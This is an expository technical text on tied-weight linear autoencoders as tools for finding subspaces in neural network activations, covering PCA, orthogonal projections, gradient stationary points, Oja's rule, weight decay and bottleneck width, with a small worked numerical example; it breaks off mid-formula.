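# Tied-weight linear autoencoders for extracting subspaces from neural network activations

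## Activations, subspaces and autoencoders

A tied-weight linear autoencoder uses a matrix to compress a vector of d numbers into k numbers, and the transpose of that matrix to expand them back to d numbers. When it is fitted to the internal states of a trained neural network, it finds a low-dimensional subspace of the space containing those states. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these autoencoders to reduce thousands of numbers to a few that they can examine, remove or alter.

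### Activation vectors

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a nonlinear function to the sums, and outputs the resulting list. For a given input, this output is the layer's *activation*, a vector x with d entries, one per neuron. Equivalently, x is a point in d-dimensional space.

It matters which list of activations a researcher uses. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish several at every layer of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The residual stream is a running sum of everything the components have produced so far. The MLP activations are the hidden values inside a layer's feed-forward block (the multilayer perceptron, or MLP), and the MLP output is the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. Each token, the word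 or word-piece that the model processes as a unit, has its own set of all of these.

Here x stands for a *centred* activation, that is, the activation minus its average over the dataset in use.

### Directions rather than single neurons

A network would be easiest to interpret if each neuron represented one recognisable property of the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes neurons in image models that respond to curves and little else, but reports that such neurons seem rare in large language models. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A LessWrong post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, mentions neurons in vision models that fire on clusters such as "poetry" and "dice". It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, in which short explanations captured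 more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%.

Suppose we multiply every word embedding (the vector a language model uses to represent a word) by an invertible matrix M, and the next layer's weights by M⁻¹. The model computes exactly what it did before, but every coordinate of the embedding now means something different. Elhage and colleagues use this argument to show that the coordinates of such a space have no special meaning. The argument fails where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the coordinates there may be meaningful.

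The alternative to looking at single neurons is to look at directions. A direction is a vector v of length 1, and vᵀx measures how far the activation x extends along it. A neuron is the special case in which v points along a coordinate axis. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if one direction represented gender.

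The *linear representation hypothesis* is the conjecture that networks represent properties of their input, usually called features, as directions in activation space. If it holds, an activation is approximately a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

How much of this is true depends on the version of the hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, on which all features are directions, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, since any feature that isn't a direction can be counted as an exception. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. Lee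 and colleagues propose stating the model, layer, feature and data for every claim. One of their cases shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that plays the board game Othello. The classifiers told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but told "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%.

The circle of weekdays also shows why the object of interest is often a subspace rather than a single direction. A circle lies in a plane, so capturing it fully takes two directions.

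Small sets of individual neurons can also account for a model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of units that explains how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, matches verbs to their subjects. About 200 MLP activations came close to reproducing the full behaviour, roughly as few as they needed with features from a sparse autoencoder, a nonlinear model whose code is usually wider than its input and has few entries active at a time. With a common scoring method, sets of MLP outputs had to be about a hundred times larger than sets of MLP activations, which the researchers attribute to the nonlinearity acting on each MLP activation separately. The case for searching beyond the coordinate axes is therefore weaker for MLP activations than for MLP outputs. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) continues this line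 of work.

Directions that don't correspond to single neurons are not necessarily useful. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) found that directions learned with supervision were best at locating the variables a model computes with, while sparse-autoencoder features were no better than individual activation coordinates.

### Subspaces and projections

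We can picture the geometry in a room. The origin is in the middle of the floor, x₁ runs along the floor, x₂ runs across it, and x₃ points straight up.

A *subspace* is a set of vectors that contains every sum and every scalar multiple of its members. In the room, the floor is a two-dimensional subspace, and any line through the origin is a one-dimensional subspace. A table top is not a subspace because it doesn't contain the origin.

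A *basis* of a subspace is a smallest set of vectors that can be scaled and added to reach every point in the subspace. For example, any two arrows on the floor form a basis for it if they do not lie along the same line. The dimension of a subspace is the number of vectors in a basis.

If the basis vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix W with these vectors as its columns has *orthonormal columns*. This means WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. For the floor, the basis vectors could be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Rotating both by 45 degrees within the floor gives (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, which are the columns of a different matrix for the same subspace.

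The *rank* of a matrix is the dimension of the set of outputs it can produce. A 3×3 matrix of rank 2 maps three-dimensional space onto a plane, and one of rank 1 maps it onto a line.

An *orthogonal projection* P sends each point to the nearest point of a subspace. For example, projecting onto the floor sends (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁, x₂, 0), like the shadow an object casts when the sun is directly overhead. Projecting a second time changes nothing, so P² = P, and the matrix is symmetric, so Pᵀ = P. If a matrix W has orthonormal columns, P = WWᵀ projects onto their span. The projection is *distortion-free* only within the subspace, where it preserves lengths and angles. It removes any component perpendicular to the subspace.

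An *oblique projection* maps points onto a subspace at a slant, like late-afternoon sun casting shadows on a floor. It might send (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (x₁ + x₃, x₂, 0). Points already on the floor stay where they are, so P² = P still holds, but the matrix P is no longer symmetric. An orthogonal projection would send a vector pointing straight up to zero, but this map sends it along x₁, so the first coordinate of the output mixes x₁ with height. Some methods use oblique projections on purpose, such as *NObSP* (2026), which uses them to decompose a network's predictions.

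### Variance and principal component analysis

Activations from many inputs form a cloud of points, whose shape is described by the *covariance matrix* C. Entry (i, j) of C is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the centred data, so the diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. An *eigenvector* of a matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix simply multiplies by a number, called its *eigenvalue*. The eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are the perpendicular axes of the cloud, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along its axis.

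Suppose two neurons each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues 9, along (1, 1)/√2, and 1, along (1, −1)/√2. The activations therefore form a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, with 90% of the variance along its long axis. Looking at either neuron alone would not reveal this.

The running example in this section is a network with three-dimensional activations. The coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ are uncorrelated and have variances 9, 4 and 1, so the covariance matrix is diagonal with these entries. The rest of the network computes an output that depends only on x₃.

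| Axis | Variance | Share of total variance | Influence on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 9 | 64% | none |
| x₂ | 4 | 29% | none |
| x₃ | 1 | 7% | all of it |

The mismatch in this artificial example can also occur in real networks. Lee and colleagues insist on distinguishing between whether a feature is linearly decodable from an activation and whether later computation uses it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) draws a similar distinction between measuring a property along a direction and intervening on it. In the example, x₁ is easy to measure, but changing it has no effect.

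*Principal component analysis* (PCA) is the standard procedure for finding the directions in which a cloud varies most. It subtracts the mean, computes the covariance matrix, and keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders* (Plaut, 2018) describes the same directions one at a time. The first is the unit vector along which the data have the greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance after the earlier ones have been removed from the data. The span of the k directions is the *principal subspace*. Projecting onto it loses less, in total squared distance, than projecting onto any other subspace of dimension k. In the running example, PCA returns the x₁ axis with k = 1 and the floor with k = 2. The floor contains 13 of the 14 units of variance but nothing that determines the output.

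### Autoencoders, untied and tied

An autoencoder finds a subspace by training instead of by a fixed procedure. *Autoencoder* (Larochelle, 2012) defines it as a feed-forward network trained to reproduce its input at its output. The *encoder* turns the input x into a *code* z, and the *decoder* turns z into a reconstruction x̂. If the code had as many entries as the input, the network could copy x trivially, so the autoencoders considered here have a *bottleneck*, a code with only k entries, where k is smaller than d. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the *reconstruction loss*, the mean of the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² over the data.

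The autoencoder is linear if both parts are plain matrix multiplications. With separate matrices for the two parts, an encoder E of size k×d and a decoder D of size d×k, it is *untied*:

z = Ex, x̂ = DEx.

With *tied weights* the decoder is the transpose of the encoder, so that a single d×k matrix W does both jobs:

z = Wᵀx, x̂ = WWᵀx.

The untied model has 2dk parameters and the tied one dk. Plaut, for example, compressed images of handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 16 with an untied autoencoder. Its two matrices hold 25,088 weights, where a tied version would need 12,544. (Many autoencoders also add constant terms, called biases. In the linear untied case Plaut shows that the best choice of biases merely accounts for the mean, so centred activations can do without them.)

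In the running example, let k = 2 and let the columns of W be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The activation (6, −2, 1) has the code (6, −2) and the reconstruction (6, −2, 0), with a squared error of 1. The reconstruction loss over the whole cloud is also 1, which is the variance along the third axis. More generally, for any W with orthonormal columns, the loss equals the total variance minus the variance that the projection retains, so minimising the loss maximises the retained variance.

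For an arbitrary W, WWᵀ need not be a projection. If W has the single column (2, 0, 0), for example, WWᵀ multiplies x₁ by 4. Training brings WWᵀ to an orthogonal projection because the loss penalizes any such stretching.

Tying halves the parameters, but its main attraction is that it gives each entry of the code a single direction. In an untied model, each entry has two candidate directions, a row of E and a column of D, which need not agree. Elhage and colleagues give this ambiguity as a reason for decoding with the transpose in their small models. (Their encoder W is Wᵀ in the notation used here.) Tying also does not appear to make a linear model perform worse. For a code of one entry, *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) notes that the best solution is a symmetric projection, so a tied model can reach it.

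### One projection under several names

The matrix WWᵀ appears in interpretability papers, often written with other letters, but few of them use the phrase "tied-weight linear autoencoder". *Disentangling Interpretable Factors with Supervised Independent Subspace Principal Component Analysis* (2024) calls the model a "linear orthogonal autoencoder" and uses the variance identity above to equate it with PCA. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) inserts a "virtual layer" into a network. This layer has the form of a tied autoencoder because it maps activations through UUᵀ, where each concept has its own block of columns in U.

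*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), the supervised method that did best in the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, can also be written using WWᵀ, though the similarity is less obvious. Lee and colleagues write it with a rotation R of the activation space and a fixed projector Π that selects k of the rotated coordinates. Together these give RᵀΠR, which equals WWᵀ if the columns of W are the k selected rows of R. *HyperDAS* (2025) likewise describes the method using a low-rank matrix with orthogonal columns. *Learned orthogonal projectors* subtract the directions to discard. *Learning Functional Subspaces for Neural Network Compression* (2026) trains P = I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U span those directions.

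These methods differ mostly in their loss, which can completely change the subspace they select. PCA and the autoencoder minimise reconstruction error, while DAS and the projectors for compression use a *behavioural loss*, which is computed on the network's output. In the running example, if only one direction can be kept, a reconstruction loss selects x₁ and a behavioural loss selects x₃. The two projections have the same algebraic form, but their subspaces are perpendicular.

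## Why tying the weights gives an orthogonal projection

Tying the weights makes WWᵀ symmetric, and minimizing the reconstruction loss makes it idempotent. Together, these properties make it an orthogonal projection. People who work with tied autoencoders often attribute the projection to tying alone. This is harmless when the model is trained to reconstruct activations, but it matters when somebody trains the same matrix with another loss, which may not make it idempotent.

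### What tying alone guarantees

For any matrix W, WWᵀ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors. Its eigenvalues are never negative, because vᵀWWᵀv = ‖Wᵀv‖² for any vector v. A tied autoencoder can therefore stretch or shrink activations along perpendicular axes, but it cannot flip them or project them obliquely.

An orthogonal projection must also satisfy P² = P. Applying a map twice squares its eigenvalues, so every eigenvalue μ of a projection satisfies μ² = μ and is either 0 or 1. WWᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the much smaller k×k matrix WᵀW. If W has rank k, WWᵀ is a projection exactly when WᵀW = I, that is, when W has orthonormal columns.

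Giving the columns of W length 1 does not by itself make WWᵀ an orthogonal projection. For example, the columns (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0)/√2 both have length 1 but are 45 degrees apart. The eigenvalues of WᵀW are then 1.71 and 0.29, so in the plane the columns span, WWᵀ scales one direction by 1.71 and the perpendicular direction by 0.29.

### How the loss sets the scale

The effect of the loss is easiest to see with a code of one entry. Let W = s·u, where u is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix C with length 1 and variance λ, and s is a number that training can adjust. If an activation extends a distance a along u, its reconstruction extends s²a, because the encoder and the decoder each multiply by s. The error along u is (1 − s²)a, and its mean square is

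λ(1 − s²)².

This is smallest at s² = 1, where it is zero. The error perpendicular to u does not depend on s.

With s = 0.8, the reconstruction keeps 0.8² = 64% of the component along u. In the running example, with u along x₁, the activation (6, −2, 1) is reconstructed as (3.84, 0, 0) instead of (6, 0, 0), and the loss along x₁ is 9 × 0.36² ≈ 1.17. With s = 1.2, the reconstructed x₁ component is 8.64, and the loss along x₁ is about 1.74. Gradient descent moves the column's length toward 1.

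The slope of this loss is −4λs(1 − s²), which is proportional to the variance. Plain gradient descent therefore corrects the length along x₁ nine times as fast as it would along x₃. If training stops early, low-variance directions are the most likely to have the wrong scale.

### The gradient and its stationary points

For a code of any width, write the reconstruction error as (I − WWᵀ)x. Averaging its squared length over the data gives

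L(W) = tr(C) − 2 tr(WᵀCW) + tr(WᵀCW·WᵀW),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The data enter this formula only through C, so a tied linear autoencoder cannot respond to any structure that leaves the covariance unchanged. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* constructs such a case. Its data contain two hidden factors that depend on each other but are uncorrelated, and one of them leaves no trace in C. The linear autoencoder misses that factor, while a nonlinear one with a single hidden unit can find it.

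To get the gradient, differentiate the terms one by one. The term −2 tr(WᵀCW) contributes −4CW. The last term is a product, so the product rule applies: varying WᵀCW gives 2CWWᵀW, and varying WᵀW gives 2WWᵀCW. Altogether,

∇L = −4CW + 2CWWᵀW + 2WWᵀCW.

Substituting W = s·u gives −4λs(1 − s²)u, in agreement with the slope above.

Training can come to rest only where this gradient is zero. Suppose W has rank k and every eigenvalue of C is positive. Write A = WᵀCW, which is the covariance matrix of the code, and B = WᵀW. Setting the gradient to zero, multiplying from the left by Wᵀ and dividing by 2 gives

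2A = AB + BA.

We can rotate the code so that B becomes diagonal, with entries b₁, ..., b_k. The diagonal entries of the equation are then 2aᵢᵢ = 2aᵢᵢbᵢ. Each aᵢᵢ is the variance of one entry of the rotated code, which is positive under our assumptions, so every bᵢ equals 1. Hence WᵀW = I, which means the columns of W are orthonormal at every such stationary point, even though we didn't constrain them to be.

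With B = I, the condition for a zero gradient simplifies to CW = WA, so C maps the span of W into itself. Since C is symmetric, k of its eigenvectors span this subspace. Every stationary point of full rank therefore has the form W = UQ, where the columns of U are k eigenvectors of C and Q is a k×k orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection).

Yang (1995), in *Projection approximation subspace tracking*, derived this result in signal processing, where the aim was to follow a subspace as new measurements arrived. Yang's theorem, which assumes that W has full rank, also shows that only the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues give a minimum. All other choices of eigenvectors give saddle points, from which the loss falls in at least one direction. Chi, Eldar and Calderbank (2012), in *PETRELS*, cite the theorem as the reason for leaving W unconstrained, since the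 global minimum is the only stable stationary point.

For k = 2, the running example has three stationary subspaces of full rank.

| Span of W | Loss | Independent rotations that lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 4 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 9 | 2 |

The last column follows a count in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019), which showed that the downhill rotations correspond to pairs of a retained axis and a discarded axis of larger variance. For instance, the plane of x₁ and x₃ retains x₃ but discards x₂. If we turn x₃ towards x₂ by an angle θ, the loss is 4 − 3 sin²θ, which falls steadily from 4 to 1 as θ goes from 0° to 90°.

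The assumption of full rank excludes some stationary points. The most obvious is W = 0, where every term of the gradient is zero. *Online Supervised Subspace Tracking* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2015) restates the theorem without a rank condition and so omits this exception. In the tied model, W = 0 is a local maximum, because for small W the loss is about tr(C) − 2 tr(WᵀCW), which is lower than tr(C) in every direction. Other excluded points use only part of the code. With k = 2, one column along x₁ and the other zero, the loss is 5 and the gradient is zero, but the loss falls as the unused column grows from zero along x₂ or x₃.

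None of these points is a minimum, so a randomly initialised W with a small enough step size should end in the principal subspace. A matrix initialised to exactly zero would never move. (If λₖ = λₖ₊₁, several subspaces tie for the minimum and training may end in any of them.)

The other assumption, that C has only positive eigenvalues, fails when there are fewer activations than dimensions. The data then have no variance along some directions, and the loss does not determine the length of a column pointing along one of them. This is a problem only if k exceeds the rank of C, because otherwise the data vary in enough directions to use every column.

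### Oja's rule

The best-known rule for learning this projection dates from 1982 and began as a model of how a neuron adjusts its synapses. For a code with one entry y = wᵀx, Oja's rule changes the weights after each input by

Δw = α(x − wy)y,

where α is a small step size. The bracket contains the reconstruction error, so the update pushes w towards the part of x that the neuron has failed to reproduce, in proportion to the neuron's output.

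For the input (3, 0, 0) and w = (0.8, 0, 0), y = 2.4 and the reconstruction along x₁ is 1.92. The error is 1.08, so the update lengthens w by 1.08 × 2.4α ≈ 2.59α. If w = (1.2, 0, 0), the reconstruction is 4.32, and the update shortens w by about 4.75α. The weights settle at length 1 without a separate normalisation step.

*Oja's subspace rule* extends this to k outputs. With the code z = Wᵀx, the update is ΔW = α(x − Wz)zᵀ, which averages to α(I − WWᵀ)CW over the data. This average and the autoencoder's gradient are zero at the same full-rank points. The rule finds the principal subspace but does not align the columns of W with individual eigenvectors.

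Kunin and colleagues identify Oja's rule with gradient descent on a tied autoencoder with k = 1. This is true up to a constant factor when w has length 1. At other lengths, the negative gradient is 2(I − wwᵀ)Cw + 2(1 − ‖w‖²)Cw, and Oja's rule lacks the second term. If we instead treat the code as fixed data and differentiate only with respect to the decoder's copy of W, we get Oja's update up to a constant factor, whatever the length of w.

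Yang's algorithm uses the same simplification. As Chi and colleagues describe it, the algorithm computes the code with the previous estimate of W, then finds the decoder that best reproduces the data from that code by ordinary least squares. Its long-run behaviour follows the average of Oja's rule multiplied by the inverse of the code's covariance matrix. The inverse cancels the dependence on variance that slows plain gradient descent along low-variance directions.

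### What untied weights leave undetermined

An untied autoencoder, with encoder E and decoder D, reaches the same reconstruction. Bourlard and Kamp proved this in 1988, and Baldi and Hornik extended the analysis to all stationary points in 1989. At the global minimum, the network projects the data onto the span of the first k principal components, as Roweis and Brody summarise in *Linear Heteroencoders* (1999). A singular value decomposition computes the same map without training. Bourlard and Kamp also showed that nonlinear units before the bottleneck cannot improve on this map if everything after the bottleneck is linear.

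So tying isn't needed to make the product DE an orthogonal projection. It affects the code. Let W have orthonormal columns spanning the principal subspace, and let G be any invertible k×k matrix. The pair

E = GWᵀ, D = WG⁻¹

has the product DE = WG⁻¹GWᵀ = WWᵀ. Every choice of G gives the same reconstructions and the same loss, so the loss cannot favour one over another.

In the running example, let k = 2 and G = diag(10, 0.1). The encoder multiplies x₁ by 10 and x₂ by 0.1, and the decoder undoes both scalings. The activation (6, −2, 1) is encoded as (60, −0.2) and still decoded as (6, −2, 0). However, distances between codes do not reflect distances between activations. The points (1, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0) are at distances 1 and 5 from the origin, but their codes are at distances 10 and 0.5. A search for the origin's nearest neighbours in code space would therefore rank them in the wrong order.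 The variances of x₁ and x₂ are 9 and 4, while those of the corresponding code entries are 900 and 0.04.

G can also change directions. With the matrix

G = [1 1; 0 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows, the first code entry is x₁ + x₂, but the decoder writes it back along x₁ alone. This is how the rows of E and the columns of D come to disagree.

With tied weights, the decoder must be the transpose of the encoder, so G must satisfy G⁻¹ = Gᵀ, which makes it a rotation or reflection of the code. Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki (2023) point out in *σ-PCA* that any linear transformation consists of a rotation, a scaling and another rotation. Tying removes the scaling, and the remaining transformations preserve lengths and angles. The distance between two codes therefore equals the distance between the corresponding projected activations, however the code is rotated. Tying doesn't determine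 what the individual entries of the code mean, so it isn't enough to recover particular components.

Bloom (2019) explains in *The topology of representation teleportation, regularized Oja's rule, and weight symmetry* that the equally good solutions of the untied model form a set of dimension k², where k is the width of the code. For the tied model the dimension is k(k − 1)/2, so the difference grows quadratically with k. For a code with 16 entries, the dimension is 256 if the weights are untied and 120 if they are tied.

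A trained untied model can still give a code with reliable distances, unlike those in the original code, if W is replaced with an orthonormal basis for the span of D's columns. The subspace stays the same.

### Weight decay makes the weights symmetric but shrinks them

Many training runs use *weight decay*, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. For an untied autoencoder the penalty is γ(‖E‖² + ‖D‖²), where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and γ sets the strength. Kunin and colleagues proved that this penalty makes the encoder and decoder transposes of each other at every stationary point.

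In the example with G = diag(10, 0.1), the encoder and decoder each have a squared size of 100.01, for a total of 200.02. The orthonormal pair has a total of 4 and gives the same reconstruction. In general, if two numbers have a fixed positive product, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal.

The proof itself is short. Write S = (I − DE)C. Setting the two gradients to zero gives γE = DᵀS and γD = SEᵀ. Kunin and colleagues show that S is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so transposing the second equation gives γDᵀ = ES. Subtracting this from the first equation gives

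(E − Dᵀ)(S + γI) = 0.

The matrix S + γI is invertible because γ is positive, so E = Dᵀ.

According to Bloom, doubling the encoder goes with halving the decoder when there is no weight decay, whereas with weight decay, doubling one would go with doubling the other.

Applying the penalty to the two matrices separately matters. Kunin and colleagues also studied a penalty on the product, γ‖DE‖², and found that it shrinks the reconstruction but leaves G as free as before. In their experiment on 20-dimensional synthetic data with a 10-dimensional code, the distance between the encoder and the transposed decoder went to zero during training only with the separate penalties.

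The cost of this symmetry is that the map is no longer a projection. In a tied model the penalty becomes 2γ‖W‖², and the loss along an eigenvector with variance λ is

λ(1 − s²)² + 2γs².

Setting the derivative with respect to s² to zero gives

s² = 1 − γ/λ

when λ is greater than γ. When λ is smaller, the best value is s = 0 and the direction disappears from the code altogether.

For the running example with γ = 0.5, the factors are 0.944 for x₁, 0.875 for x₂ and, if the code were wide enough to include it, 0.5 for x₃. With k = 2, the map sends the activation (6, −2, 1) to (5.67, −1.75, 0). Applying the map again shrinks the result further. Subtracting the reconstruction from the activation leaves 5.6% of x₁ and 12.5% of x₂, whereas subtracting a true projection would remove both completely.

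The amount of shrinkage depends on how the loss is scaled. Kunin and colleagues sum the squared errors over all data points instead of averaging them. In the notation used here, their shrinkage factor for n data points is 1 − γ/(nλ), so a fixed penalty has less effect as the dataset grows. The loss here is averaged, so adding data does not reduce the shrinkage.

Weight decay does not change which directions have the largest variance, so W still spans the principal subspace unless γ exceeds any of the k largest eigenvalues. Replacing the columns of W with an orthonormal basis for their span after training corrects the scale. Without this step, WWᵀ slightly shrinks activations within the subspace, most of all along the directions with the least variance.

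### Activations with a non-zero mean

The derivation so far assumes the activations are centred. If they have a mean m that isn't subtracted, the matrix in the loss becomes C + mmᵀ, the average of xxᵀ. The autoencoder then has to reproduce the mean as well as the variation around it, and may use one of its directions for the mean.

If the activations in the running example had mean (0, 0, 10), the average squares of the three coordinates would be 9, 4 and 101. With k = 1, the autoencoder would then select x₃, even though it varies least. With k = 2, it would select x₃ and x₁, and the loss would be 4 instead of 1. It would select x₃ because of its large mean, regardless of how x₃ influences the output. A large mean on any other axis would have the same effect.

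A bias solves the problem. Let the reconstruction be WWᵀx + b, where b is a vector of d trainable numbers. For a fixed W, the best b is (I − WWᵀ)m. Substituting this back gives

x̂ = m + WWᵀ(x − m),

so the model subtracts the mean, projects, and adds the mean back. Kunin and colleagues give the same derivation for the untied model, and it carries over because it involves only the product of the two matrices. The reconstructions lie on a plane through m that is parallel to the subspace, as a table top is to the floor.

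The bias has to be in the decoder. An encoder bias c adds Wc to the reconstruction. This term lies in the span of W's columns, but the offset the reconstruction needs, (I − WWᵀ)m, is perpendicular to that span once the columns are orthonormal. Subtracting the mean m from the activations before training removes the need for a bias.

### Other losses need an explicit constraint

The proof that W becomes orthonormal relied on the reconstruction loss. With a behavioural loss it can fail in two ways.

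A loss may leave some columns of W unconstrained. Suppose we train W with k = 2 so that the third coordinate of WWᵀx matches x₃, the only coordinate that influences the output in the running example. One column along x₃ with length 1 brings this loss to zero. The other can then point along x₁ with any length. If its length is 3, WWᵀ multiplies x₁ by 9.

A loss may also reward columns whose length is not 1. Suppose the later layers classify inputs by the sign of x₃, and training uses the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−q)), where q is the third coordinate after applying WWᵀ, counted as positive when it has the correct sign. For an activation with x₃ = 1 and a column s·(0, 0, 1), q equals s². The loss is 0.31 for s = 1 and 0.02 for s = 2, and it keeps falling as s grows. The trained map would lower the loss by amplifying the signal, and a researcher could mistake the improvement for evidence about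 the subspace.

Xie and colleagues prove that orthonormal columns emerge without a constraint in a supervised problem, but only after replacing the single output direction with a complete orthonormal set. Multiplying the error by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change its length, so the loss in the proof reduces to the reconstruction loss. Their algorithm for the original supervised problem imposes UᵀU = I as a constraint.

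One way to impose the constraint is to write the projection in a form that does not depend on the scale of the trained matrix. For any d×k matrix V of rank k,

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

is the orthogonal projection onto the span of V. *Exponentially convergent stochastic k-PCA without variance reduction* (2019) uses this expression when it introduces PCA, and then switches to the simpler WWᵀ with orthonormality as a constraint. (Its W is Wᵀ here.) Doubling V changes nothing, because the inverse in the middle cancels the factor.

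*QR factorisation* also produces a W with orthonormal columns. It factors V as WR, where R is upper triangular, meaning that its entries below the diagonal are zero. For instance, the columns (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0) become (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). A researcher can train V and differentiate through the factorisation, or take an ordinary gradient step on W and factorise the result.

The *Cayley parametrisation* starts from a d×d matrix K that is skew-symmetric, which means Kᵀ = −K. The matrix

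R = (I − K)(I + K)⁻¹

is then always orthogonal, and any k of its columns can serve as W. In two dimensions K has a single free number. If it is 0.5, R is a rotation with 0.6 on the diagonal and 0.8 and −0.8 off it. The optimiser can change K freely without ever leaving the set of rotations. The drawback is the inverse of a d×d matrix, which is expensive when activations have thousands of entries.

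The *Householder parametrisation* builds W from reflections. For a non-zero vector v, the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/‖v‖² reflects every point across the hyperplane perpendicular to v. A product of reflections is orthogonal, so its first k columns are orthonormal. k reflections are enough to reach every k-dimensional subspace, so only the k vectors need training.

Xie and colleagues work on the subspace directly. If g is the ordinary gradient of the loss with respect to W, they use

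(I − WWᵀ)g,

which removes the part of the gradient that lies inside the current subspace, since movement within the subspace cannot change it. They then rotate W along this direction instead of adding a multiple of it, so the columns stay orthonormal. If W is (1, 0, 0) and the remaining gradient points along x₃, the step produces (cos θ, 0, sin θ) for some angle θ, which has length 1 whatever the step size. For losses such as linear and logistic regression, a step costs on the order of dk operations.

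A weaker alternative is to add a penalty such as ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. This makes the columns of W only approximately orthonormal, because a small violation can lower the total loss if it improves the behavioural score enough. Distributed alignment search trains a rotation instead, so its projection is exact at every step. For methods that use a penalty or no constraint at all, the eigenvalues of WᵀW at the end of training measure how far the map is from a projection.

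## How the bottleneck width sets the dimension of the subspace

The reconstructions of a tied linear autoencoder with bottleneck width k lie in a subspace of at most k dimensions. Researchers have to choose k before training, and there are several methods for doing so. These methods measure different things, and on some activations the values of k they give differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

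### Rank and remaining error

The reconstruction WWᵀx is a weighted sum of the k columns of W, with the entries of the code as weights. Every reconstruction therefore lies in the span of these columns, so the rank of WWᵀ is at most k.

The data determine how much of this capacity the optimum uses. Let r be the rank of C, the number of dimensions in which the activations vary at all. At the optimum, the reconstructions span exactly min(k, r) dimensions. If k is larger than r, the autoencoder reproduces the data perfectly with r directions, and the rest of W does not affect the loss. A little weight decay shrinks this unused part to zero, and WWᵀ then has rank r.

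With a small dataset, r can be far below d. Ten centred activations span at most nine dimensions, so a width of 9 gives zero training error whatever the activations represent.

At the optimum, the loss is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues, λₖ₊₁ + ... + λ_d. To see why, suppose W has orthonormal columns. Let uᵢ be the i-th unit eigenvector of C, and let cᵢ = ‖Wᵀuᵢ‖² be the share of its squared length that lies in the subspace. The retained variance is then the sum of λᵢcᵢ over all i. Each cᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to k, so the retained variance is largest when cᵢ = 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and cᵢ = 0 for the rest.

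For the running example, with variances 9, 4 and 1, this gives:

| k | Subspace | Remaining error | Retained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ axis | 4 + 1 = 5 | 64% |
| 2 | plane of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 93% |
| 3 | whole space | 0 | 100% |

The formula can also be used to check training. *Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (2019) studies an untied linear autoencoder with 16 inputs, four hidden units and data whose eigenvalues are evenly spaced from 1 to 16. The optimum keeps the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 16, 15, 14 and 13, so its loss is 1 + 2 + ... + 12 = 78. The network has 2,517 stationary points if solutions that differ only by an invertible change of code are counted as one. As with tied weights, the map at each stationary point keeps some eigenvectors and discards the rest, which *Complex-Valued Autoencoders* (2011) proves for the full-rank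 case. The saddle point closest to the optimum keeps the eigenvector with eigenvalue 12 instead of the one with 13, and has a loss of 79. A training run that levels off there appears to have converged to the optimum, and the error can be detected only by comparing the result with the eigenvalues.

### Ties and nested subspaces

Suppose x₃ also had variance 4. With k = 2, the loss would be 4 for the plane spanned by x₁ and x₂, by x₁ and x₃, or by x₁ and any direction between x₂ and x₃. Two training runs could return quite different planes with the same loss. A width of 1 or 3 would avoid the problem, because neither separates the two equal eigenvalues.

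Exact ties are unlikely in real activations, but near-ties cause similar trouble. Researchers estimate C from a sample, and a small error in the estimate can change which of two similar eigenvalues is larger. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the damage. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, gave a version that needs a gap only between the true eigenvalues. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states it as

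sin Θ ≤ 2‖Ĉ − C‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁),

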